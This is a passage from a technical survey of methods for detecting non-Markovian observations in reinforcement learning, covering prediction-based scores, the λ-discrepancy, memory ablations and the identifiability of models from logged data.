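2. Subtract the forest's predictions from the actual observations to get residuals. The prediction for each entry averages only the trees whose training sample happened to leave that entry out, which is called an out-of-bag prediction.
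3. Split the residuals in time order, with the first 70% for training and the last 30% for testing.
4. Fit two ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, to the training residuals. One uses oₜ and aₜ. The other also uses the two previous observations and actions.
5. Compute the mean squared errors of the two regressions on the test residuals, E_M without history and E_H with it.

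The score is then

MVS = (E_M − E_H) / E_M

with negative values set to 0. If E_M = 0.50 and E_H = 0.29, the score is 0.21/0.50 = 0.42, so history removes 42% of the remaining error. If E_H were 0.52, the ratio would be −0.04 and the score 0.

The forest is meant to prevent false alarms. In the Pendulum task, the agent observes the angular velocity and the cosine and sine of the angle, which together are Markovian. The next cosine depends on the product of the sine and the velocity. A linear regression can't form this product, but the change in the cosine over the last step approximates it well. History would therefore improve predictions in a purely linear comparison, even though a better model of the current observation would make it unnecessary.

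Out-of-bag predictions are a weaker safeguard for a log than for independent data. *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022) explains that they are close to predictions made by leaving out one entry at a time. In a log, the trees that leave out one entry have usually trained on its neighbours, which may contain almost the same noise. The forest also trains on the whole log, including the part later used for testing. Mysore acknowledges a similar leak in the choice of the regressions' penalty, and suggests leaving out whole blocks of time instead.

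The second stage can detect only linear effects of history. The earlier coloured-sign example would therefore score about 0, even though a random forest given the history could predict every colour.

The score is also relative to the remaining error, which makes it difficult to compare across environments. Adding unpredictable noise of variance 10 to the outcome in the worked example raises the errors to 10.50 and 10.29 and lowers the score from 0.42 to 0.02, although history removes exactly as much error as before. Averaging can hide a violation too. Mysore computes the score separately for each number in the observation and reports the mean. If one of 17 numbers scores 0.85 and the rest score 0, the mean is only 0.05, so the separate scores are worth checking.

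### The earlier version, based on causal discovery

*Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) computed an earlier score of the same name using PCMCI, a method for finding which variables in a set of time series directly influence which others, and after what delay. According to *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020), PCMCI first discards irrelevant past variables through repeated independence tests, then applies a second test to the links between variables. Mysore measured dependence by partial correlation, the linear correlation between two variables after accounting for others.

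In a Markovian log, the links should reach back only one step. The 2025 score therefore adds up the significant links at lags k of 2 or more:

score = ∑ (k − 1) · |partial correlation| · (−ln p) / (N² ∑ₖ (k − 1))

Here p is the link's p-value and N is the number of variables. This score has no upper limit and depends on the length of the log. With four variables and lags up to 5, a single link at lag 3 with a partial correlation of 0.28 contributes 0.04 if p = 10⁻⁵. In a log about ten times as long, the same correlation would have a p-value near 10⁻⁵⁰ and contribute 0.40.

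Mysore tested the score on agents trained with PPO on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip upward. Scores were near zero on the unaltered tasks, and adding correlated noise raised them and lowered returns. In CartPole, agents with scores of 0.2 to 0.3 had returns of 200 to 250, and those with scores of 0.7 to 0.9 had returns below 100. Strong independent noise also sharply lowered CartPole returns, but the score stayed near zero, so a low score didn't mean the observations were good enough to act on.

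### Scores under correlated noise

The 2026 experiments added three simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and two more learning algorithms, A2C and SAC. The SAC software works only with continuous actions, which left 16 pairs of environment and algorithm. Mysore trained each agent on clean observations, collected a log and then added AR(1) noise to the log. The experiments used six values of α, the share of the error that carries over from one step to the next, ranging from 0 to 0.9. Each condition was run with ten random seeds, for a total of 960 runs.

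The table gives the Spearman correlation between α and the score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with α and −1 if the score always falls, however large or small the changes are.

| Environment | Numbers in the observation | PPO | A2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.76 | −0.28 | −0.76 |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Acrobot | 6 | −0.50 | −0.47 | – |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.64 | 0.52 | −0.72 |
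| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.33 |

The score rose significantly in 7 pairs and fell significantly in 8. In those 7 pairs, it rose for all ten seeds.

Mysore then compared three scores on a fresh set of logs. The MVS again rose in 7 of the 16 pairs. A linear Granger score, which measures the reduction in error without a forest, rose in 3, and a score based on PCMCI rose in none. The PCMCI result is weak evidence about the 2025 method, because this score was the share of significant links at lag 1 or more. It therefore included lag-1 links, which run from the current observation to the next and also occur in a Markovian process.

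### Why the score can fall

Mysore attributes the falling scores to the forest, which may be flexible enough to learn the noise pattern as well as the dynamics when the observation contains few numbers and a trained agent moves very regularly. The regressions would then have nothing left to detect in the residuals. Mysore's suggestions include using a smaller forest, using a linear first stage, or skipping the first stage and accepting more false alarms.

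The forest can't be the whole explanation, because the Granger score doesn't use one and its correlation with α was still negative in 12 of the 16 pairs. The number of observed variables is also a poor guide to whether scores rise or fall. CartPole has four and its scores rose, while Walker2d has 17 and its scores rose, fell or stayed flat depending on the algorithm.

It is also possible that history really does become less useful as α grows. Suppose the true reading has variance 1 and carries over a share φ of its value at each step, and the sensor adds noise like Mysore's. With ideal linear predictors and the same three-step window, the scores would be:

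| α | Slow signal (φ = 0.9) | Signal with no persistence (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.072 |

For the slow signal, even independent noise causes a violation, as it did for the tank with a constant temperature. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015) shows that such readings follow an ARMA(1,1) process, in which the previous step's noise affects the next reading. At α = 0.9, where the noise is most correlated, the signal and the noise fade at the same rate, so their sum is itself an AR(1) process. There is then no violation, because the agent needs only the latest reading to predict the next.

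The signal without persistence behaves the opposite way, because only the noise connects one reading to the next. This may be why the score worked best on HalfCheetah, whose dynamics Mysore describes as noisier. If so, α is a poor measure of the violation's size, and some of the "inverted" scores may be correct.

Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, study a linear system in which one variable influences another. They prove that the gain from adding the first variable to the forecast is its direct effect multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is its correlation with the variable already in the model. At ρ = 0.5 the gain is 75% of the direct effect, and at ρ = 0.95 it is about 10%. Persistent noise makes consecutive readings more correlated, so adding an older reading improves the forecast less.

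### CartPole without velocities

Mysore's clearest result comes from hiding part of the state in CartPole, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. The observation normally contains the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Mysore set both velocities to zero in the observation and trained PPO agents with and without the two previous observations as extra input, using five seeds for each.

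| Observation | Score, random policy | Score, trained policy | Return without history | Return with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 500 | 500 |
| Velocities hidden | 0.002 | 0.421 | 43 | 500 |

When the log came from a trained agent, the score correctly identified which agents needed history. When it came from an agent that acted at random, the score was 0.002 and showed no violation, although the velocities were just as hidden. Mysore suggests that a trained agent stays in a narrow range of states where the missing velocities matter more. But the laws of motion are the same for both agents, and two successive positions reveal the velocity in either case, so this looks like a missed violation. A possible cause worth checking is that some windows of history cross from one episode into the next. An agent that acts at random drops the pole often, and large errors at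 each restart could hide the small ones that history would remove.

In the noise experiments, random agents scored near zero in every environment, which Mysore takes as evidence that the method doesn't raise false alarms. The same doubt applies here. The random agents' logs contained the same correlated noise as the others, so they can't show how the score behaves when there is no violation.

### Training under noise

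To test whether the noise affects learning, Mysore also trained agents with the noise present throughout training. Returns at α = 0.9 were significantly lower than at α = 0 in 13 of the 16 pairs. With SAC, HalfCheetah's return fell from 8,920 to −42 and Walker2d's from 4,244 to 318. With PPO, CartPole's fell from 500 to 53.

These losses reflect both history dependence and higher noise variance. The variance of AR(1) noise is 1/(1 − α²) when the fresh disturbances have variance 1, so it rises from 1 at α = 0 to about 5.3 at α = 0.9. Mysore acknowledges this and leaves a version with equal variances to future work. Giving the fresh disturbances a variance of 1 − α² would keep the noise variance at 1.

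It is also unclear whether the baseline included noise. The published paper describes α = 0 as independent noise, but Mysore's earlier version calls it the clean baseline. CartPole's perfect return of 500 fits the earlier description better. An episode ends when the pole tilts by about 0.2 radians, and an agent without memory could hardly balance it if the noise in the angle had a standard deviation of 1 radian. If the baseline was clean, the 13 losses include the effect of adding any noise at all.

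### What a high or low score tells a practitioner

A high score on held-out data is good evidence that the current observation is missing information that the recent past can supply, provided that the environment didn't change during the log. The score has no established threshold, and Mysore gives no error rates for it, whereas the formal tests have them. The analyst should therefore estimate what scores to expect by chance by scoring logs simulated from a fitted Markovian model, as with those tests. If the real log's score is clearly higher, the next step is to train an agent with a short window of history and check whether its return improves, since better predictions of the next observation don't always lead to better decisions.

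Measuring how much history a trained agent uses cannot replace this comparison, because an agent can use history it doesn't need. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) measures how strongly an agent's outputs respond to each earlier observation. Some of its agents with memory relied on observations from about ten steps back in ordinary CartPole, where the current observation is enough.

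A score near zero is much weaker evidence. A T-maze with a long corridor would score about zero because the starting colour falls outside the three-step window. The coffee robot would too, because its moves are Markovian and the MVS measures only how well the next observation is predicted, not the reward. The analyst can add the reward to the prediction target, lengthen the window, use a flexible model in both halves of the comparison, and score logs from more than one policy, including a trained one. A measure based on value estimates, such as the λ-discrepancy, is more suitable for information that matters only to later rewards.

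## Testing with value estimates and added memory

A prediction score can be high even when missing history doesn't affect the return, and near zero when it does. A practitioner can test for an effect on the return by comparing two estimates of the same policy's value, or by training agents with and without memory and comparing their returns.

### The λ-discrepancy

When observations aren't Markovian, one-step TD and averaged returns can converge to different values. Allen and colleagues turn this disagreement into a measure. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the action values that TD(λ) reaches for the same policy at two settings, λ₁ and λ₂. The λ-discrepancy is the distance between them, for example the root-mean-square difference:

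Λ = √E[ (Q₁(o, a) − Q₂(o, a))² ]

The average is over the observation-action pairs that occur when the agent follows the policy. Other weights are allowed, as long as every pair the agent can reach has a positive weight. An analyst can therefore estimate Λ from a log by fitting both sets of values to it and averaging the squared differences over its entries. The analyst doesn't need to know the hidden states, but the policy must be the one that generated the log.

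If the agent in the undiscounted T-maze goes up with probability p whatever colour it saw, the value estimates from one-step TD and averaged returns differ by |p − ½| at the starting squares and agree everywhere else. The difference is largest when the agent always turns the same way, and it is zero when p = ½ because the starting colour then has no effect on the expected reward.

The average difference depends on how the observations are weighted. An episode with L corridor squares has L + 2 observations, and only one of them is a starting square, so the root-mean-square difference is |p − ½| / √(L + 2). For an agent that always goes up at the junction, this is 0.19 with 5 corridor squares and 0.07 with 50, even though the difference at the start is ½ in both mazes. The analyst should therefore check the largest difference as well as the average. Allen and colleagues weighted all observations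 equally in their small problems because weighting them by how often they occur gave less consistent results in the T-maze.

The two values of λ should also be far apart. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.95, the two estimates for the same agent differ by 0.37 at the starting squares when the corridor has 5 squares, but by only 0.04 when it has 50. For long delays, one of the two estimates should use complete returns.

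The definition uses action values because averaging over actions can hide a difference. The two-state problem has only one observation, and in a long log both methods give that observation the same overall value. But if the agent chooses A 80% of the time and γ = 0.9, the two methods' estimates differ by about 0.22 for A and about 0.86 for B.

### Why almost any policy reveals a discrepancy

Allen and colleagues prove that if one memoryless policy has a non-zero discrepancy for a given pair of λ values, then a memoryless policy drawn at random also has one with probability 1.

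The proof uses the fact that TD(λ) values solve linear equations whose coefficients vary smoothly with the policy's action probabilities. The difference between two such solutions is an analytic function of those probabilities, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. In the T-maze, the function is p − ½, which is zero only at p = ½.

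A particular policy can still be an exception. Deterministic policies need special care because, like the exceptions, they make up a set with no volume among all stochastic policies. If a log from a deterministic controller shows no discrepancy, the practitioner can add a little randomness to the controller's actions and collect a new log.

A non-zero discrepancy can also be too small to detect. In a log of 200 T-maze episodes, the estimated difference at the starting squares has a standard error of about 0.035 when p is close to ½. A policy with p = 0.51 has a true difference of 0.01, which takes about 10,000 episodes to detect at two standard errors. Because the differences are squared, sampling noise makes the estimate of Λ positive even when the true value is zero. To see how large the estimate gets by chance, the analyst can compute it on logs simulated from a fitted Markovian model,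 as with the earlier tests.

### When the discrepancy is zero

For λ below 1, TD(λ) in effect swaps hidden states that look alike. Allen and colleagues' second theorem shows that this swapping changes nothing exactly when each observation comes from only one hidden state. The discrepancy is then zero for every policy. Such a process is called a block MDP. One state may still produce many observations, as when a robot sees the same room from different angles.

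The discrepancy can also be zero in processes that are not block MDPs. For example, a vending machine might jam at random on one purchase in ten. The hidden states "will jam" and "won't jam" look the same, but they always occur in the same proportions, so the past doesn't help tell them apart. Allen and colleagues prove that a process is equivalent to an MDP if its transitions always mix the look-alike states in fixed proportions, so a discrepancy of zero is correct for such a process.

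In a few processes, however, the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though memory would help.

### Parity Check

In Allen and colleagues' example, Parity Check, the agent first sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then reaches a white junction. The four colour pairs are equally likely. The correct turn is up if the colours match (red with pink, or blue with cyan) and down if they don't. Let a correct turn earn 1 and a wrong turn −1.

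Either colour on its own leaves the chance of a match at one half, so a memoryless agent's expected reward is 0 at every observation, whatever its policy. Averaged returns and one-step TD both estimate a value of 0 everywhere, so they show no discrepancy. Yet an agent with one bit of memory can earn 1 every time by storing the first colour, then replacing it with whether the second colour matched.

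Even a memory bit set at random can expose the problem. Suppose the bit is set to 1 with probability 0.7 after red and 0.4 after blue, and then never changes. Of the episodes in which the agent sees pink with the bit at 1, 64% started with red. From there, an agent that always goes up earns 0.27 on average. One-step TD still gives a value of 0, because pink and cyan are equally likely at the junction whatever the bit is, so the two estimates now differ.

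In the experiments, almost every randomly chosen one-bit memory revealed a discrepancy. Small changes to the problem, such as making the four starts unequally likely, revealed one even without memory, which suggests that cases like Parity Check are rare. Adding a random memory to a true MDP creates no discrepancy, so a practitioner can run the test with and without added memory.

### Using the discrepancy to train a memory

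Allen and colleagues also trained memories to reduce the discrepancy. They began with small POMDPs, including the T-maze and the Tiger problem, for which they could compute the discrepancy exactly. For each problem, they drew 100 random policies, kept the one with the largest discrepancy and adjusted a memory to reduce that discrepancy. Policies that then learned to use this memory earned higher returns. In Parity Check, training without memory did no better than acting at random.

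They then added the discrepancy to PPO with a recurrent network. The network learns two value estimates with different λ, and training penalises the squared difference between them as well as each estimate's own error. The second estimate adds about 12% to the number of parameters. They tested the method on four large problems:

| Problem | What the agent observes | What it needs to remember |
|---|---|---|
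| Battleship, 10×10 grid | Whether its last shot hit | All its earlier shots and their results |
| PacMan | Eleven yes-or-no signals, mostly about nearby walls, food and ghosts | Where it is and which food it has eaten |
| RockSample, 11×11 and 15×15 grids | Its position and noisy readings of whether rocks are good | Which rocks it has checked and collected |

Over 30 runs per problem, the agents trained with the extra discrepancy loss learned faster and reached significantly higher returns than ordinary recurrent PPO and memoryless PPO. On the larger RockSample grid, the other agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. On the small POMDPs, the extra loss made no difference because recurrent PPO was already close to optimal.

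Some of the improvement may come from tuning, since the search covered up to 400 combinations of settings for the new method and 20 for each of the others. The network also compares state values, not action values, so it can miss differences like the one in the two-state problem.

Allen and colleagues also point out that their theorems are about the values that TD(λ) eventually reaches, but the two estimates have not converged during training. They may differ because one is converging more slowly, even if the memory is adequate. The penalty can also pull the estimates together when the memory is inadequate. It still helped in these experiments, and Allen and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A test based on the discrepancy should use estimates that were fitted without the penalty and have stopped changing.

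### Comparing agents with and without memory

A discrepancy shows that history improves predictions of reward, but history may still not improve decisions. If the T-maze's junction had a single exit that gave a reward of 1 after blue and 0 after red, the discrepancy at the starting squares would be ½, but the agent would have nothing to decide and so no use for memory.

The direct test, called a memory ablation, is to train one agent with memory and an otherwise identical agent without it, then measure the gap in their returns. Mysore's CartPole experiment with hidden velocities was one example. In a simulator, the practitioner can also give an agent the missing information directly. Both tests require training new agents, so neither can be done with a log alone.

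*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* presents POBAX, a set of test problems based on this comparison. It calls an environment memory-improvable if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, other factors being roughly equal.

The extra information should be something that memory could supply. In Battleship, an agent that sees the ships needs only 14 shots to sink all four, since they cover 14 squares, and no amount of memory could match that. A fairer comparison is an agent that sees a chart of all its past hits and misses, because an agent with a perfect memory would know the same things.

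The paper sorts partial observability into eight common types. POBAX has tasks for five of them:

| What is missing | Tasks in POBAX |
|---|---|
| Parts of the scene that are out of view | Ant and HalfCheetah robots seen in single images; Crafter, a survival game |
| The condition of objects | T-maze, RockSample, Crafter |
| The agent's location or the map | Two mazes, Battleship, Crafter |
| Positions or velocities | Walker and HalfCheetah with velocities only; the two image tasks |
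| Features that change between episodes | The two mazes, Battleship |
| Exact values, because of added noise | None |
| Other agents' policies | None |
| A long random sequence, such as a shuffled deck of cards | None |

The Crafter task also hides the player's inventory, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. The paper leaves other agents' policies to specialised benchmarks and excludes random sequences because they test only the length of memory. According to the paper, agents without memory already do well on some standard tasks with added noise.

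The experiments compared three methods with memory: recurrent PPO, recurrent PPO with the λ-discrepancy, and PPO with a transformer, a network that looks back over a long window of inputs. Across 30 runs per task, all three did better than the memoryless agent but worse than a benchmark with more information, which was either another agent or a calculated optimum. This is what one would expect if memory recovers some of the missing information.

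The results are weaker evidence for the λ-discrepancy itself. On 5 of the 11 tasks, including the T-maze and the larger RockSample grid, the best settings used the same λ for both value estimates. Both estimates then have the same target values, so any benefit on those tasks must have another cause, such as training two estimators.

### What can fake a gap

A network with memory can outperform a memoryless one for reasons unrelated to remembering. The POBAX paper tested simulated robots whose observations left out either positions or velocities. Recurrent agents with these partial observations usually did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state. The memoryless agents already had all the information, so the recurrent network must have been easier to train or better suited to the task.

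This also affects some of POBAX's own comparisons. On RockSample and the two velocity-only tasks, the agents with more information used recurrent networks because these performed better, while the agents with less information were memoryless. The performance gap therefore reflects differences in both information and network type.

Widening the network's hidden layers also improved returns on the Walker task with velocities only. The gain from 32 to 64 units was larger than the gain from 64 to 256. An agent whose memory adds many parameters may therefore do better because its network is larger, rather than because of the memory itself.

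Training four agents makes it possible to separate these effects: with and without memory, on partial observations and on the full state. Suppose they earn the following returns:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Partial observations | 50 | 70 |
| Full state | 80 | 95 |

Memory adds 20 on partial observations and 15 on the full state, where there is nothing to remember. So only about 5 of the 20 probably comes from recovering missing information, which makes the gain of 20 weaker evidence of a harmful violation than it would be on its own. The subtraction is a rough guide, since the other benefits of a larger network may differ between the two rows.

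Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten simple video games for this purpose, each in a fully and a partially observable version. They define two measures:

- The observability gap is the return of an agent with memory on the full version minus its return on the partial version.
- The memory bias is the return with memory minus the return without it, both on the full version.

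Across seven types of memory and five runs each, the bias was always negative, so adding memory lowered returns when it wasn't needed. Two of the types, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same returns on the partial versions, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GDN's observability gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 more negative. GDN was apparently better at recovering the missing information and worse in other respects, which you couldn't tell from the returns alone.

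### What can hide a gap

A negative memory bias can cancel out a real benefit from remembering. If remembering raises performance by 0.1 but the added memory makes training harder and lowers it by 0.1, an ablation shows no gap. In two games, Wang and colleagues found that adding memory layers beyond a point tended to worsen the bias, while a larger memory state tended to reduce the observability gap. A practitioner who finds no gap should try more than one memory size.

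They also found that irrelevant earlier screens influenced the agents' value estimates in the fully observable games. Disturbing one old screen could change an agent's actions much later. Unnecessary memory can make an agent less reliable even if its average return looks fine.

Poor tuning can also hide a gap. Results from POPGym, an earlier benchmark, suggested that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship, but it clearly helped in the POBAX experiments. The POBAX paper attributes such disagreements to small differences in tuning and testing, and notes that many earlier studies used default settings. Even the number of parallel copies of the environment matters. In one maze, 256 copies generally gave better results than 64 for the same total number of steps. Each agent in a comparison should get its own search over settings, with the same budget.

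If the task is too hard to explore, neither agent learns anything and the gap between them is zero. POBAX leaves out a third maze because all three methods with memory struggled to find its rare rewards.

Finally, the learning rule may prevent an agent from using the memory it has. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies a control problem with an exact solution. The agent observes one variable and can push it, but a hidden second variable pushes it too. The lowest possible cost is 0.1989 with memory and 0.2196 without, so ignoring history raises the cost by only about 10%.

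Gözel calculates that an actor trained with a one-step critic settles, on average, at a policy that costs 35% more than the best memoryless one. The critic attributes the hidden variable's lasting influence to the visible variable, so it greatly overestimates how fast costs rise as the visible variable moves away from zero. The actor then corrects these movements far too strongly.

Gözel also trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The median costs were:

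| Input | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.3175 | 0.2338 |
| Last 32 observations | 0.3165 | 0.2265 |

Ideal use of history would lower the cost to 0.1989, but none of the agents learned to use it that well, so an ablation at either λ would suggest that history helps little or not at all. In Gözel's words, "Input memory is not used memory". The input also left out the agent's own pushes, which may have made the hidden variable harder to infer. Raising λ, by contrast, cut the cost by more than a quarter for both kinds of agent.

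Training time may also have mattered. In an earlier implementation with shorter training, agents with stacked observations reached the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9, but this advantage disappeared in the longer runs with standard software. Because both the software and the training length changed, it is unclear which was responsible.

If an ablation shows no gap, the practitioner can repeat it with a higher λ and longer training. The λ required depends on how long the hidden variable's influence lasts. At λ = 0.97, Gözel's formula gives an excess cost of 29.6% over the best memoryless policy in the standard problem, but only 3.9% if the hidden variable fades twice as fast.

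## When the logged data cannot settle the question

A test on a log can detect history dependence only if the policy that produced the log sometimes acts in a way that reveals it. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The records include many late deliveries on that lane, but no shipments just after one. A model in which delays persist and a model in which they don't therefore predict the same records. Another ten years of records under this policy wouldn't help distinguish them, but a single shipment on the lane just after a late delivery could provide some evidence.

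### Two models that predict the same log

In the T-maze of Murjani and Patel, described earlier, the agent can wait, which produces a coin flip, or run, which repeats the first observation, called the cue. We compare two models of this maze. The cue model is the three-state automaton that stores the cue. The blind model has one state and predicts a fair coin flip whatever the agent does.

Suppose the behaviour policy always waits. Both models then give every possible log of T steps the same probability, 2⁻ᵀ. The policy still reaches each of the two cue states half the time, so a log can cover every automaton state without showing whether the cue matters. To distinguish the models, the agent has to run after seeing the cue. If it sees "left", runs and sees "right", the cue model gives those observations probability 0 and the blind model gives them 1/4.

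Two models are equivalent under a policy if they give the same probability to the observations in every history the policy can produce. For such models, an analyst's relative confidence in the two never changes. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(M | log) / Pr(M′ | log) = [ Pr(M) / Pr(M′) ] · [ L(M) / L(M′) ]

where L is the probability a model gives to the logged observations, given the logged actions. Equivalence makes L(M) = L(M′), so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, however long the log is. (L must not be zero, but a log that both models rule out can't occur if either is right.) Murjani and Patel also proved the theorem and the T-maze result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

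The same reasoning applies to any test of the Markov property. The blind model is Markovian, and under the waiting policy the cue model produces logs with the same distribution. A test that wrongly rejects the blind model 5% of the time will therefore reject the cue model equally often. This can happen even in two-step problems. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a family of them that produce the same data over any number of episodes, and the differences can lie entirely in actions the agent never tries.

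### Searching for a disagreement

Murjani and Patel give a procedure, PEC, that decides whether two finite models are equivalent under a policy. It needs the models and the policy, but no log:

1. Run both automata together on the same actions and observations, beginning with the pair of starting states.
2. At each pair of states, compare the two models' probabilities for the next observation, for every action the policy can take.
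3. If the probabilities differ for some action, stop and return the pair and the action.
4. Otherwise, add the pairs that the policy can reach in one more step to a queue, and examine the next pair in the queue.
5. If the queue runs out, return a certificate that the models are equivalent under the policy.

If the policy can't reach any disagreement, the two likelihoods are equal because they are products of identical factors. If it can, the likelihoods are equal up to the first disagreement and differ just after it.

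The T-maze has only three pairs to examine, since the blind model has one state. With waiting as the only action, both models predict a fair coin at all three pairs, and PEC returns a certificate. To find the missing experiment, the analyst runs PEC again with both actions allowed. The search now stops at the pair "the cue was left" and "blind", where running shows "left" with probability 1 in one model and ½ in the other. Because the queue puts nearer pairs first, waiting once and then running is a shortest experiment that separates the models.

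PEC's running time is proportional to |Q| · |Q′| · |A| · |O|, where |Q| and |Q′| are the numbers of states in the two automata, |A| is the number of actions and |O| is the number of observations. It doesn't depend on the length of the episodes. Checking every history would take far longer, since even two actions and two observations allow about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 steps. PEC certified two models with about a million joint states in 4.65 seconds. It also agreed with a brute-force check of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried, 2,500 of them random and 1,200 built to be equivalent.

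The basic version assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history. The freight planner breaks this assumption because it sometimes uses the lane, but never just after a late delivery. PEC would record that the planner sometimes uses the lane, and would report a disagreement just after a late delivery. The remedy is to add the policy's memory to the joint state. Here that memory is one bit for whether the planner is currently avoiding the lane. This works whenever a finite automaton can keep track of which actions the policy allows.

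### When the probabilities are estimates

Two estimates of the same probability almost never match exactly, so on estimated tables the exact comparison finds false disagreements nearly everywhere. PEC then has to ignore differences below some tolerance τ. Let η be the largest error in the estimates and γ the smallest real difference between the models where they disagree. Equal probabilities can look at most 2η apart, and different ones look at least γ − 2η apart, so the answer is right if

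2η < τ < γ − 2η

With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, any tolerance between 0.2 and 0.3 works. Once η reaches γ/4, no tolerance is safe. In an experiment with γ = 0.5 and 600 trajectories per model, the errors were about 0.07 to 0.10. Every tolerance tried within the safe range gave the right answer, but one above it produced a false certificate.

Those trajectories came from a policy that visited all the relevant states and actions. A log from an agent that always waits contains no data on running, so the two models' predictions about running must come from another source, such as expert knowledge or an earlier experiment.

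### What offline learning assumes

The same difficulty limits algorithms that learn a policy for a regular decision process from a fixed log. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) presents RegORL, which first builds an automaton from half of the log by merging histories of the same length if similar continuations follow them. It then replaces the observations in the other half with automaton states and passes the result to an ordinary offline algorithm for MDPs.

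With enough episodes, RegORL finds a policy within ε of the optimum with high probability, provided the log meets two conditions. It must contain the states and actions that an optimal policy would use, and the behaviour policy must make different automaton states distinguishable. This second condition means that for any two states that can occur at the same time step, the probability of some continuation must differ by at least μ₀ > 0. In the T-maze with an agent that always waits, the continuations after "left" and "right" follow the same coin-flip distribution, so μ₀ = 0. RegORL would tend to merge the two cue states and lose the cue.

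A small μ₀ is also a problem. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) corrects a mistake in the earlier proof, and the number of episodes in the guarantee now grows as 1/μ₀² instead of 1/μ₀. The paper also shows that μ₀ can shrink exponentially with episode length. In its version of the T-maze, each corridor square shows one of two patterns at random, so any particular sequence along 20 squares has a probability of about one in a million. The probabilities of single continuations then differ by at most about that much.

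They solve this by comparing sets of continuations, such as all those in which the agent at some point goes north and receives a reward. From the start of the corridor, this set has probability ½ if the goal is to the north and 0 if it is to the south, however long the corridor is. On a navigation task called Mini-hall, the new method earned an average reward of 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for an existing automaton learner. The guarantee still requires the probabilities to differ for at least one of the chosen sets, and comparing sets can't help if the agent never makes the informative move.

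Neither paper provides a way to check distinguishability. Murjani and Patel calculated μ₀ exactly for four small environments, two of which are bandits (slot machines with several arms). They did this first under a behaviour policy that never takes one of the actions, and then under a policy that does.

| Environment | Action never taken | μ₀ without it | μ₀ with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | Run | 0 | 1/2 |
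| Rotating bandit | Pull arm 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cheat bandit | Pull arm 2 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Rotating maze | Move | No states to compare | 9/256 |

The assumption failed in the first three. It held in the rotating maze, but only because an agent that never moves can be in just one automaton state at each time step. PEC certified the two candidate models as equivalent in all four, so a log that satisfies the assumption may still not distinguish two models.

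Three failures out of four are weak evidence of how often real logs fail, because all four policies leave out an action completely. Counting the actions in these logs would reveal the gap. To recover the whole automaton, Cipollone and colleagues separately assume that every action has a positive probability in every state, and these policies violate that assumption too. The gap in the freight records is harder to find because the planner uses every lane. It appears only in a count of how often the planner chooses each lane after a late delivery on it.

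### When there are no two candidates

PEC compares two fully specified models with finitely many states and observations. An analyst who suspects that a particular event matters can write down one model that stores the event and one that doesn't, then use PEC to compare them. But a certificate covers only that pair, and if PEC finds a disagreement, some third model may still be equivalent to the true one.

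Whether a log can single out one model from a whole class is an open problem. Checking the models pair by pair soon becomes impractical. With one action and two observations, there are 160,675 ways to connect five automaton states, which makes about 13 billion pairs, not counting different choices of probabilities.

### Collecting data that can answer the question

The safest rule is to collect data with a policy that gives every action a positive probability after every history. Every history possible in the environment can then occur in the log, so two models that make different predictions for any of these histories are not equivalent under the policy. If the freight planner sends 5% of shipments down the lane even after a late delivery, a thousand late deliveries yield about 50 informative shipments. If the chance of another delay is 40% when delays persist and 10% when they don't, the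 planner should expect about 20 of those shipments to be late in the first case and 5 in the second.

The choice must be random, not based on information missing from the log. If the planner used the lane after a late delivery only when a phone call confirmed that it was clear, the records would contain the right combination but would make delays look less persistent than they are. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that recorded behaviour can fail to identify the effects of actions when hidden information influences the choice. Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which no learner can avoid losses in the worst case from any amount of recorded behaviour alone, but one well-chosen intervention is enough to avoid them.

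Continuous actions need to vary in ways that the state doesn't determine. Suppose x is a room's deviation from its target temperature and a controller always sets the heater to a = −x. The models x′ = 0.9x + 0.2a and x′ = 0.8x + 0.1a then both predict x′ = 0.7x, although the heater's effect is twice as large in the first. Adding a random amount to a makes their predictions differ. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies linear systems with Gaussian noise and shows that if this extra variation is weak, a model can fit the log well and still make large errors in predicting the effects of actions outside it. For a process that depends on history, the actions should also vary among histories that end in the same state.

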